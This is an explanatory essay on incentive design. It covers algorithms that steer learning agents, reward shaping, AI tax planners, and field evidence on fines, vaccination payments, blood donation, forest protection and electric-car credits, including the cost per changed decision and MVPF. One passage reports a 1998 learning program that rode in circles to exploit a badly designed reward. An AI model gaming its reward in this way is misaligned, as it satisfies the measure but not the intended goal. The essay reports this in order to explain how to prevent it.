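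*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, November 2026) extends this approach to games with several moves in which the designer sees only the moves players make. Its method learns the payoffs, computes the best target and steers players to it during play. Over T rounds, the distance from the target shrinks like T^(−1/4) and the average payment like T^(−1/8). Zhang, Farina and colleagues had left open whether a designer who saw only the moves could find and reach the best target during play, even with known payoffs. The new method also needs fewer rounds to learn the payoffs. For one player with ten options, the guaranteed number of rounds is about a hundred times smaller than in the 2025 paper, ignoring constants.

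Both methods for steering learners rely on players learning separately for each signal or setting the designer announces. Yorulmaz and Başar assume that a player starts afresh in each new setting and picks up where they left off when they return to it. Software can be written to learn this way, but a commuter who hears that today is "setting 2" will still remember yesterday's traffic and may let that affect their choice.

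### Steering a crowd

A designer can't study thousands of players separately. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) uses mean-field games (MFGs), in which each player responds to what the crowd as a whole is doing.

Suppose a city wants half its commuters on an early train and half on a late one, and the commuters don't mind which they take. Like Sandholm's toll, the payment depends on how many people currently choose each option. If 70% take the early train, the scheme pays nothing for that train and 0.4 for the late one. At 60%, the payment for the late train falls to 0.2, and at 50% it reaches zero.

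The full problem has several steps, and the designer may not know where each choice leads. The designer assumes the most favourable possibility that fits the data and pays people to follow the best plan for that case. If the plan does worse than expected, their behaviour shows where the assumption was wrong. The designer changes the plan only when the data on some choice have doubled, so changes are rare. People must also learn well over every stretch of rounds, not just on average since the start. Otherwise they could respond badly to a new plan for a long time and still do well on average because of their gains under the old one.

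Widmer and colleagues prove that when people have no preferences of their own, the average payment and the average shortfall from the best outcome both shrink like T^(−1/4) for a standard learning method. When people do have preferences, the designer must keep offsetting them. Suppose the early train is worth 5 to every commuter and the late one is worth 3. The city has to pay 2 per trip on the late train, or 1 per commuter on average, for as long as it wants an even split. The scheme's payments approach a baseline that cancels all such differences, which can be wasteful. If the designer knows only that no trip is worth more than 6, the baseline pays every commuter an extra 1, which doesn't change anyone's choice. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that other schemes may cost less.

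The paper's main text includes no test of the scheme, which needs unusually good data. The designer must see how the whole crowd is distributed and get a noisy reading of how much one randomly chosen person gained at each step. A transport authority, for example, can count passengers far more easily than it can measure how much they enjoyed the trip.

### Probing and estimating

Two papers from 2026 let the designer learn people's costs but assume that people immediately respond to each offer with their best choice. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a planner sets a payment or charge per unit for each participant. If a household gets 3 for every unit of electricity it saves and chooses to save 4 units, saving the fourth unit must cost it about 3. The planner fits a curve to many such responses, leaving out households that save nothing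 or as much as they can, because many different rates would have produced the same response.

A planner that always offered the rate that currently looked best would keep seeing nearly the same response and learn little about how participants respond to other rates. The planner therefore sometimes offers random rates, but only when its information falls below a threshold that rises over time. The random offers become rarer, and participants' behaviour gets closer to the target.

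This work defines the planner's "regret" as the total squared distance between the participants' behaviour and the target. Over *t* rounds, it grows like t^(2/3), ignoring a logarithmic factor. In a follow-up, *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, Vasileiou and colleagues allow participants to affect one another and lower the rate to √t, using a slightly different measure based on the cost to society. After a million rounds, t^(2/3) is 10,000 and √t is 1,000.

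The follow-up also deals with costs that vary from day to day. A household may save less on a cold day, and ignoring this would bias the planner's curve. The planner therefore makes each random offer three times. The planner combines the responses from two different days, whose variations are unrelated, and uses the third response to check that the household isn't close to its limits.

Both methods performed as predicted in simulations, with 100 runs for three independent participants and 10 for three who affected one another. In a further test, the true costs followed a wavy pattern that the planner's curve could only approximate. The error in the planner's rates then levelled off above zero, because more data can't correct a curve of the wrong shape.

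### Rewards for learning programs

Programmers also add rewards to help a single program learn faster, and a badly chosen reward can change what it learns. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described training a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this, with a method called potential-based reward shaping. The programmer gives every situation *s* a score Φ(s), called its potential, and pays a bonus for moving from *s* to the next situation s′:

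> bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the weight the program puts on rewards one step later. Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres. The bicycle gains 1 for each metre it moves towards the goal and loses 1 for each metre it moves away, so a full circle earns no bonus. From 10 metres away, every route to the goal earns a total bonus of 10, so the bonus doesn't change which route is best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any bonus of a different form can change the best behaviour in some environment.

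Besides saving time, shaping can affect which equilibrium several learners reach. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed this in 2011, and also showed that shaping leaves the equilibria themselves unchanged.

Programs can also learn which rewards to offer. In 2018 Tobias Baumann, Thore Graepel and John Shawe-Taylor trained a planning program to reward and punish two learners. The program chose each reward or penalty by predicting how it would change the learners' behaviour. The learners learned to cooperate in games where they would otherwise have defected. In some games they kept cooperating after the researchers switched the planner off, while in others the planner had to keep intervening.

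The AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce introduced in 2020, applied this idea to income tax. Simulated workers with different skills gathered materials, traded and built houses, while a planner learned which tax rates to set. The planner aimed for a high value of equality multiplied by total output, and scored 16% higher on that measure than a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The workers also learned, and some alternated between high and low incomes to reduce their tax.

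When people played a simplified version of the game online, the AI tax schedule did about as well as Saez's formula on equality and output, and better on a measure that gives more weight to the poor. In 2025 Seth Karten and colleagues replaced the simple workers with up to 100 language-model agents based on American census data. Their planner's schedules again produced more total welfare than Saez's formula, but this result comes only from simulated workers.

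## What happens when people are paid to change

In most of the examples so far, a payment changed what an outcome was worth to people without affecting their other motives. In practice, people sometimes do less of something when they are rewarded for it, or more of it when they are fined. More often a payment works, but most of the money goes to people who would have acted the same way without it.

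### A fine that made parents later

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. The contract didn't mention a penalty. After counting late pick-ups for four weeks, the researchers had six randomly chosen centres announce a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came at least ten minutes late. For comparison, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Twelve weeks later, the centres dropped the fine without giving a reason.

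| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, with the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, with the fine | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness climbed for several weeks, settled at more than twice its original level, and didn't fall when the fine ended.

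Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment in ten centres and recorded each family's behaviour. The managers agreed to let the economist Ariel Rubinstein, who had suggested changes to the design, phone them about the study. Lateness rose again, most among families who had often been late before, and rose a little further after the fine ended. But both studies were small and came from the same two researchers. In a later online survey, people who imagined being such parents said a fine would make them more punctual. This is weak evidence against the result, because they could say so without having to be punctual.

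### Small rewards for effort

Small rewards can backfire too. In *Pay Enough*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) gave 160 students 60 shekels each to spend 45 minutes on 50 questions from a university entrance test. Three of the four groups also got a reward for each correct answer. In a second experiment, 90 pairs of high-school students collected for charity door to door, and some pairs also earned a percentage of the amount they collected.

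| Extra reward | Average correct answers | Average collected by each pair, in shekels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 239 |
| 0.1 shekels per answer, or 1% of the collection | 23.1 | 154 |
| 1 shekel per answer, or 10% of the collection | 34.7 | 219 |
| 3 shekels per answer | 34.1 | Not tested |

The smallest rewards cut test scores by 19% and collections by 36%. With only 40 students or 30 pairs in each group, differences this large would appear by chance a little less than one time in ten. Much of the fall in test scores came from students who barely tried. Eleven of the 40 offered 0.1 shekels got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with six of those offered nothing extra and none of those offered more.

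People don't seem to expect a small payment to lower performance. Gneezy and Rustichini asked 53 students to act as employers who would earn 1 shekel for each question another student answered correctly on a test. The employers could keep the whole shekel or give 0.1 shekels of it to the test taker, and 46 chose to give it.

A more recent field experiment, *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024), also found that students collected less for charity with low pay than with no pay. Non-monetary rewards worked better than both.

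### Why a payment might backfire

A fine or reward can carry information. Before the fine, parents in Haifa didn't know what the day-care centre would do if they were often late, and it might have expelled their child. Suppose a parent would pay 10 to avoid the hurry and inconvenience of being on time, and 12 to avoid worrying about how the centre will react to lateness. The parent comes on time. The centre then announces a fine of 3, and the parent concludes that nothing worse will happen, which halves the worry to 6. The worry and the fine now add up to 9, which is less than 10, so the parent comes late. With a fine of 5, the total would have been 11, and the parent would have come on time. If the centre drops the fine, the parent still comes late, because the parent has already learned that the centre is lenient and the worry stays at 6.

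Guilt could explain this example instead of worry. Parents who saw the teacher's extra time as a kindness might have felt they shouldn't abuse it. Once it had a price, they could buy as much as they liked. This explanation doesn't fit the last four weeks as well, because the extra time was free again and the guilt should have returned. Gneezy and Rustichini also had to assume that people keep treating something as a commodity once it has had a price. They couldn't determine which explanation was right.

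They also suggest that the fine may have moved the parents from one equilibrium to another. A single late family makes the teacher stay, but when several are late, each does little extra harm because the teacher has to stay anyway. Lateness could then persist after the fine that started it was removed.

The reward may also be too small. A student who answered all 50 questions correctly at 0.1 shekels each would earn 5 shekels, which hardly seems worth 45 minutes of hard thinking. Students without the extra reward didn't make this calculation. Dessi and Rustichini describe an interpretation in which these students took the 60 shekels as payment for doing their best, while a separate payment for each answer made effort seem optional.

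### Blood donors

Blood donation was long the standard example of a good deed that money would spoil. For about 40 years, the World Health Organization's guidelines have opposed paying donors, on the grounds that payment would discourage altruists and attract people with infections. Much of the early evidence came from surveys and hypothetical questions.

*Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2013) reviewed studies of real donors in Switzerland, Italy, the United States and Argentina. Of the 19 rewards studied, 18 increased donations. The exception was a free cholesterol test, although health checks had been among the most popular rewards in surveys. The effective rewards ranged from T-shirts and $5 gift cards to a paid day off work, and the more valuable ones had larger effects. The studies that checked safety found no sign that rewards made the blood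 less safe.

Macis suggests several reasons why these donors behaved differently from people in the earlier studies. They didn't know anyone was studying them, so they may have worried less about looking greedy. The rewards looked like thank-you gifts rather than pay. Donors could usually collect them just for turning up, so they had less reason to hide an illness.

Some of the extra donations replaced donations that would have happened anyway. In an American experiment with nearly 100,000 people, *Rewarding Altruism?* found that rewards also drew donors away from blood drives without rewards, and that donations dipped briefly after the offer ended. Total donations still rose, but a blood bank that counted only the people who came to the rewarded drives would have overestimated the effect.

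### Payments for vaccination

The best evidence on the side effects of paying people comes from Sweden. In *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2021) randomly offered some adults under 50 about $24 to get a first dose within 30 days. Official records showed that the offer raised the share who did so by 4.2 percentage points, from 71.6%. Asking people to think of others who would benefit, to write down arguments for vaccination or to take a quiz on vaccine safety did not raise vaccination rates by a statistically significant amount.

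The same team then looked for the harms critics had predicted. Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2023), in *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, found that people who had been offered money were no less likely than others to get their second and third doses, for which nobody paid them. They also felt just as much moral duty to get vaccinated, trusted vaccine providers just as much and thought the vaccines were just as safe. The data were good enough to rule out even fairly small harms on each of the 21 measures.

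*Financial Incentives for COVID-19 Vaccination* (Ternovski, Jilke and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging trial, in which the researchers worked with the German city of Ravensburg to write to all its adults. At half the addresses, one person's letter offered €20 for getting vaccinated at one of seven public events, plus another €20 if more than 900 residents did so. The offer didn't raise vaccination. Of the people who got it, 1.7% came to the events, compared with 2.0% of similar people at other addresses. Others living with them were slightly less likely to get a booster there (1.0% compared with 1.3%).

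That small drop disappeared when the researchers included later events not listed in the letters. The early events had long queues and ran out of vaccine, so people may have put off going, perhaps because they thought the queues were full of people who had come for the money. The trial suggests that payments can affect the recipient's family. It is a poor test of whether money persuades people to get vaccinated, because there wasn't enough vaccine for everyone who already wanted it.

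### When to expect crowding out

Economists call it crowding out when a payment weakens people's other reasons to act. The payment can still work overall. If a reward attracts ten extra volunteers but puts off four existing ones, there are six more than before. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2011), in *Economic incentives and social preferences*, surveyed 50 experiments and found that crowding out was common, but that in some cases the payment and people's better motives reinforced each other.

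*Policy makers believe money motivates more than it does* reports that reviews of vaccination payments found a small positive effect on average, no effect in many studies and a negative effect in a few. Some of the negative evidence is about what people say they would do. In *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025), one in seven vaccine-hesitant adults were willing to get vaccinated without payment but declined when asked to consider being paid. The experience with blood donors suggests that some of them might not have acted on that answer.

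Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, in *Why Incentives Don't Crowd Out Prosocial Motivation*, offer a reason why vaccination payments seldom backfire. People get vaccinated partly to protect themselves, so getting vaccinated isn't a pure signal of generosity that payment could spoil. Collecting for charity is closer to a pure signal. How much people care about the cause also seems to matter. *The Interactive Effect of Incentive Salience and Prosocial Motivation on Prosocial Behavior* found that drawing attention to a reward helped more when people cared less about the cause, including in an appeal to 22,468 university alumni.

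A payment therefore seems most likely to backfire when it is very small, people were acting mostly out of goodwill, and it changes what they think others expect of them. A designer who fears this can test the payment on a random part of the group first, or pay a sum large enough to matter, though a larger sum raises a different problem.

### The cost of each changed decision

Suppose a designer offers a payment *s* to everyone who does something. Without the offer, a share *a* of people would do it, and with the offer a share *b* do. For every 100 people, the designer makes 100*b* payments but gets only 100(b − a) extra actions. So:

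> cost per changed decision = s × b / (b − a)

Payments to people who would have acted anyway are called inframarginal, and they make up a share a/b of the total. In the first Swedish trial, a payment of $24 (*s*) raised the vaccination rate from 71.6% (*a*) to 75.8% (*b*). Each extra vaccination therefore cost $24 × 75.8/4.2 = $433, and 94% of the money went to people who would have got vaccinated without it.

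The same team later offered people $20 to get a booster (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2026, *Incentives, Surrogates, and Long-run Vaccination*). Within 30 days, 45.2% of those offered the money got one, compared with 32.3% of those who weren't, which works out to $70 per extra booster. The payment had a larger effect than in the team's earlier study, and fewer people would have got the shot without it.

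Raising the payment costs more than you might expect from the formula, because everyone who gets vaccinated receives the increase. Suppose that doubling the first payment to $48 had brought the share vaccinated to 79%. For every 100 people, the total bill would have risen from $1,819 to $3,792, and 3.2 more people would have been vaccinated. That is $617 for each of them, although the average over all the extra vaccinations, including those gained with the first $24, would be $512.

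Targeting can reduce the cost. In this example, a payment of 20 works better on young people, who are also less likely to act without it:

| Who gets the offer | Would act anyway | Act with the offer | Cost per changed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 young people | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 old people | 90 | 92 | 920 |
| Both groups | 130 | 142 | 237 |

Even if a payment has the same effect in every group, it is cheaper to pay the groups least likely to act without it, because less money goes to people who would have acted anyway. The first Swedish payment raised vaccination by similar amounts in all the groups the researchers compared. In a group where only half would have got vaccinated without the payment, the same effect would have cost $310 per extra vaccination instead of $433.

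The designer has to target people by something they can't easily change. A government that offers payment only to people still unvaccinated after three months will save money once, but next time people will wait for the offer. Those who got vaccinated promptly may also resent getting nothing.

### Paying forest owners in Uganda

In 2017 Seema Jayachandran and colleagues reported a randomised trial of payments for protecting forests. A Ugandan conservation group offered forest owners in 60 villages 70,000 shillings a year, about $28, for each hectare of forest they left standing. Owners in 61 other villages got no offer. Over two years, tree cover fell by 4.2% in the villages with the offer and by 9.1% in the others. The researchers found no sign that owners had cut down trees on nearby land instead.

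The formula gives a rough estimate of the cost of saving a hectare of forest. Two years of payments came to $56 per hectare, and the share of forest that survived rose from 90.9% to 95.8%. If the programme had paid for every hectare, each hectare saved would have cost about $1,100. But only 32% of eligible owners signed up, and if they owned 32% of the forest, the cost was about $370 per hectare saved.

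On that assumption, the enrolled land would have lost at least 15% of its trees without the programme, well above the average. So the programme doesn't seem to have attracted mainly owners who had no plans to cut, the usual fear with voluntary schemes. The estimate would change if the owners who signed up had larger forests than the rest.

Owners can also leave the parcels they plan to clear out of the contract and collect payments for the others. In a 2024 study in Mexico, Santiago Izquierdo-Tort, Jayachandran and Santiago Saavedra tested a remedy. Some landowners got the usual contract, which let them choose which parcels to enrol, and others got one that required them to enrol all their forest. More owners broke the stricter contract, but it reduced deforestation further and saved about four times as much forest for the same money.

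### Electric-car credits

From 2010 the United States offered buyers of new electric cars a tax credit of up to $7,500. Jianwei Xing, Benjamin Leard and Shanjun Li estimated in 2021 that 70% of the early credits went to households that would have bought an electric car anyway. If every buyer received the full credit, the government spent $25,000 ($7,500/0.3) for each additional car. They also found that giving poorer households a larger credit would have been more cost-effective, because fewer of them would have bought an electric car without it.

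In 2022, Congress added income limits to the electric car tax credit, along with requirements on where the cars were made. Hunt Allcott and colleagues estimate that in 2023 the revised credit cost about $32,000 for each additional electric car. If every buyer got the full credit, this implies that about 77% would have bought an electric car anyway. The share would be higher if the average credit was smaller.

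The cost per additional car doesn't measure the benefit of that car. If the buyer would otherwise have chosen an efficient hybrid, the credit saved little fuel. But early sales may help manufacturers learn to make cheaper cars, and the calculation leaves out this benefit to later buyers.

### Earning the payment without doing the good

A measured reward can draw effort away from whatever the measure leaves out (see "Paying for results when actions are hidden"), and can lead people to produce more of the measured thing than anybody wants. In 2012 Northern Ireland began paying businesses about 5.9 pence for each unit of heat from a wood-burning boiler, while the wood needed to produce it cost about 4.4 pence. A business with a 99-kilowatt boiler could make roughly £13,000 a year above its fuel costs by running it day and night, whether or not it needed the heat. The equivalent scheme in Great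 Britain cut the rate after a set amount of use. The scandal over the lack of such a limit in Northern Ireland helped bring down its government in 2017.

Payments for reducing something harmful can encourage people to make more of it first. Under a United Nations scheme, some chemical plants earned carbon credits for destroying waste gases that trap heat. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported in 2015 that plants in Russia produced far more of these gases once they could earn credits by destroying them. The designer can prevent this with a fixed limit on how much waste earns credits, based on production before the scheme began.

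People may also falsify the measure or find a way round the rules. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated in 2003 that teachers or administrators cheated on tests in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago's elementary-school classrooms each year, and that cheating increased when more depended on the results. The American car credit's limits on income and manufacturing didn't apply to leased cars, which legally counted as commercial vehicles, so many customers leased instead of buying.

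A designer can make gaming less profitable by checking a random sample of claims. Suppose a false claim earns 100 and an inspector checks one claimant in 20. A fine of 2,000 for each false claim caught would remove the average gain. A designer who can only withhold the payment would have to inspect everyone, because cheats would lose nothing by trying.

### After the payments stop

Some of an early rise in the rewarded behaviour may come from people who would have acted later without the reward. The researchers in the booster trial could measure this because they followed participants' vaccination records for 22 months.

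| Reward for getting a booster within 30 days | Increase after 30 days, in percentage points | Increase after 22 months, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 13.0 | 8.6 |
| 1% chance of $2,000 | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| $20 to a charity | 4.7 | 0.6 |
| Choice of the three | 10.9 | 6.8 |

About two-thirds of the early effect of the $20 payment lasted. Because the researchers had paid everyone who came in the first 30 days, each lasting extra booster cost about $105, rather than the $70 implied by the early effect. The charity donation mostly brought forward boosters that people would have got anyway. Campos-Mercade and colleagues found no drop in uptake of the next dose, for which they offered no incentive.

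The end of the electric-car credit on 30 September 2025 caused a similar shift in timing. Buyers rushed to beat the deadline, and sales in the fourth quarter were little more than half those in the third. Comparing the two quarters would overstate the credit's effect.

A forest owner who leaves trees standing this year can cut them down next year, whereas a vaccination can't be undone. Jayachandran and colleagues therefore counted the benefit in Uganda as a delay in carbon emissions. They estimated that the delay alone was worth 2.4 times what the programme cost. A longer delay would require the programme to keep paying.

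*Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) combined experiments in which 2,894 farmers, fishers and other resource users made 44,540 decisions about conservation. On average, payments increased conservation. People did not conserve less after the payments ended than if they had never been paid, which is a theoretical risk of paying them. However, the experiments were games with small stakes, and real owners may have many years to change their minds.

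Payments can have lasting effects when they get people past a difficult start. A 2019 Cochrane review of more than 30 trials found that smokers who were offered rewards for quitting were about one and a half times as likely as other smokers in the trials to be non-smokers at least six months later. The effect continued in trials where the rewards had ended, though most of the smokers still failed to quit. Designers of repeated payments can find out whether a habit has formed by stopping the payments for a random group.

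### What it costs to raise the money

A government has to raise the money it pays out, and most taxes discourage something useful. Suppose 1,000 workers each earn 100 a day and pay 30 in tax. Raising the tax to 31 would bring in another 1,000 a day if everyone kept working. But if seven workers quit because the job is no longer worth it, the government collects 31 from each of the other 993, or 30,783, only 783 more than before. The workers together are worse off by almost 1,000, so each extra 1 of revenue costs them about 1.27.

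Economists call the extra 0.27 the excess burden of the tax. Its size depends on the tax and on how strongly people react to it. In guidance from 1992, the US government told agencies to assume 0.25.

Campos-Mercade and colleagues point out that the $433 in payments for each extra vaccination is a transfer. But raising that money at an excess burden of 27 cents per dollar costs society about $117, in addition to the work of running the scheme and the trouble people take to get vaccinated.

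### The marginal value of public funds

In 2020 Nathaniel Hendren and Ben Sprung-Keyser used a single measure to compare 133 changes in American policy, from tax cuts to health insurance for children. The marginal value of public funds, or MVPF, is what a policy is worth to the people it affects for each dollar it costs the government in the end:

> MVPF = what people would pay for the policy's effects ÷ its net cost to the government

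The net cost includes later effects on the government's budget. If a school programme costs $100 and its pupils later pay $60 more in tax because they earn more, the net cost is $40. If they pay $100 more, the programme has paid for itself, and its marginal value of public funds (MVPF) counts as infinite.

For example, of every 100 people offered the first Swedish payment, 75.8 earned the $24, a total of $1,819. The 71.6 who would have got vaccinated anyway gained the full $24 each. The other 4.2 needed some of it to make up for their reluctance. If they gained half of it on average, the recipients gained $1,769 in total. The effects on everyone else are harder to know, so the last two rows of the table use invented values.

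| Effects counted, per 100 people offered $24 | Value to people | Net cost to the government | MVPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments only | $1,769 | $1,819 | 0.97 |
| Each extra vaccination is also worth $300 to others | $3,029 | $1,819 | 1.67 |
| Each also saves the government $200 | $3,029 | $979 | 3.09 |

Payments to people who would have been vaccinated anyway hardly lower the MVPF in the first row, because the recipients value the money. They matter more in the other rows, where they reduce the number of extra vaccinations per dollar. The scheme would pay for itself if each extra vaccination saved the government $433, which is the cost per changed decision.

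The government can decide whether a policy is worth funding by comparing the policy's MVPF with that of the tax that pays for it. The tax above takes 1.27 from workers for every 1 it raises. If that money funds a policy with an MVPF of 3.09, recipients and others gain 3.09 for each 1.27 that workers lose. If the policy's MVPF is 0.97, they gain only 0.97 for the same loss, so the policy makes sense only if the people who gain need the money more than those who pay.

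Hendren and Sprung-Keyser found the highest values, averaging more than 5, for spending on the health and education of poor children, which often paid for itself. Policies for adults mostly fell between 0.5 and 2. In 2024, Robert Hahn and colleagues applied the method to 96 environmental policies. Generally, subsidies for wind power and home solar panels scored above 2, and other subsidies, including those for electric cars, scored around 1. Fuel taxes cost society less than 70 cents for each dollar they raised because, like congestion charges, they also reduce harm.

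### Objections to the measure

The economists Jorge Luis García and James Heckman argue that governments should instead look at a policy's net benefit, meaning its total benefits minus its total costs, including the excess burden of the taxes that pay for it. The two approaches can rank policies differently. Suppose two programmes each cost 100 at the start:

| | Value to people | Later savings for the government | Net cost | MVPF | Value minus net cost |
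|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 200 | 90 | 10 | 20 | 190 |
| Programme B | 500 | 0 | 100 | 5 | 400 |

Programme A does more for each dollar of net cost, and ten copies of it would produce 2,000 in benefits for the same net cost as programme B. But if there is demand for only one copy, or if the government has only 100 to spend this year, programme B is the better choice. The MVPF also describes a small change to a policy, whereas a large expansion may reach people who benefit less.

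The MVPF can also be sensitive to its assumptions. The later savings often depend on forecasts of what children will earn decades from now. When the net cost is close to zero, a small change in a forecast can move the MVPF from 5 to 50 or to infinity. The value to people is also hard to measure when they misjudge their own interests. The table for vaccination assumes that the 4.2 people who needed persuading gained at most $24 each. The payment was worth more than that to them if they had underestimated the risk from COVID-19, and less if it led them to ignore a well-founded medical worry.
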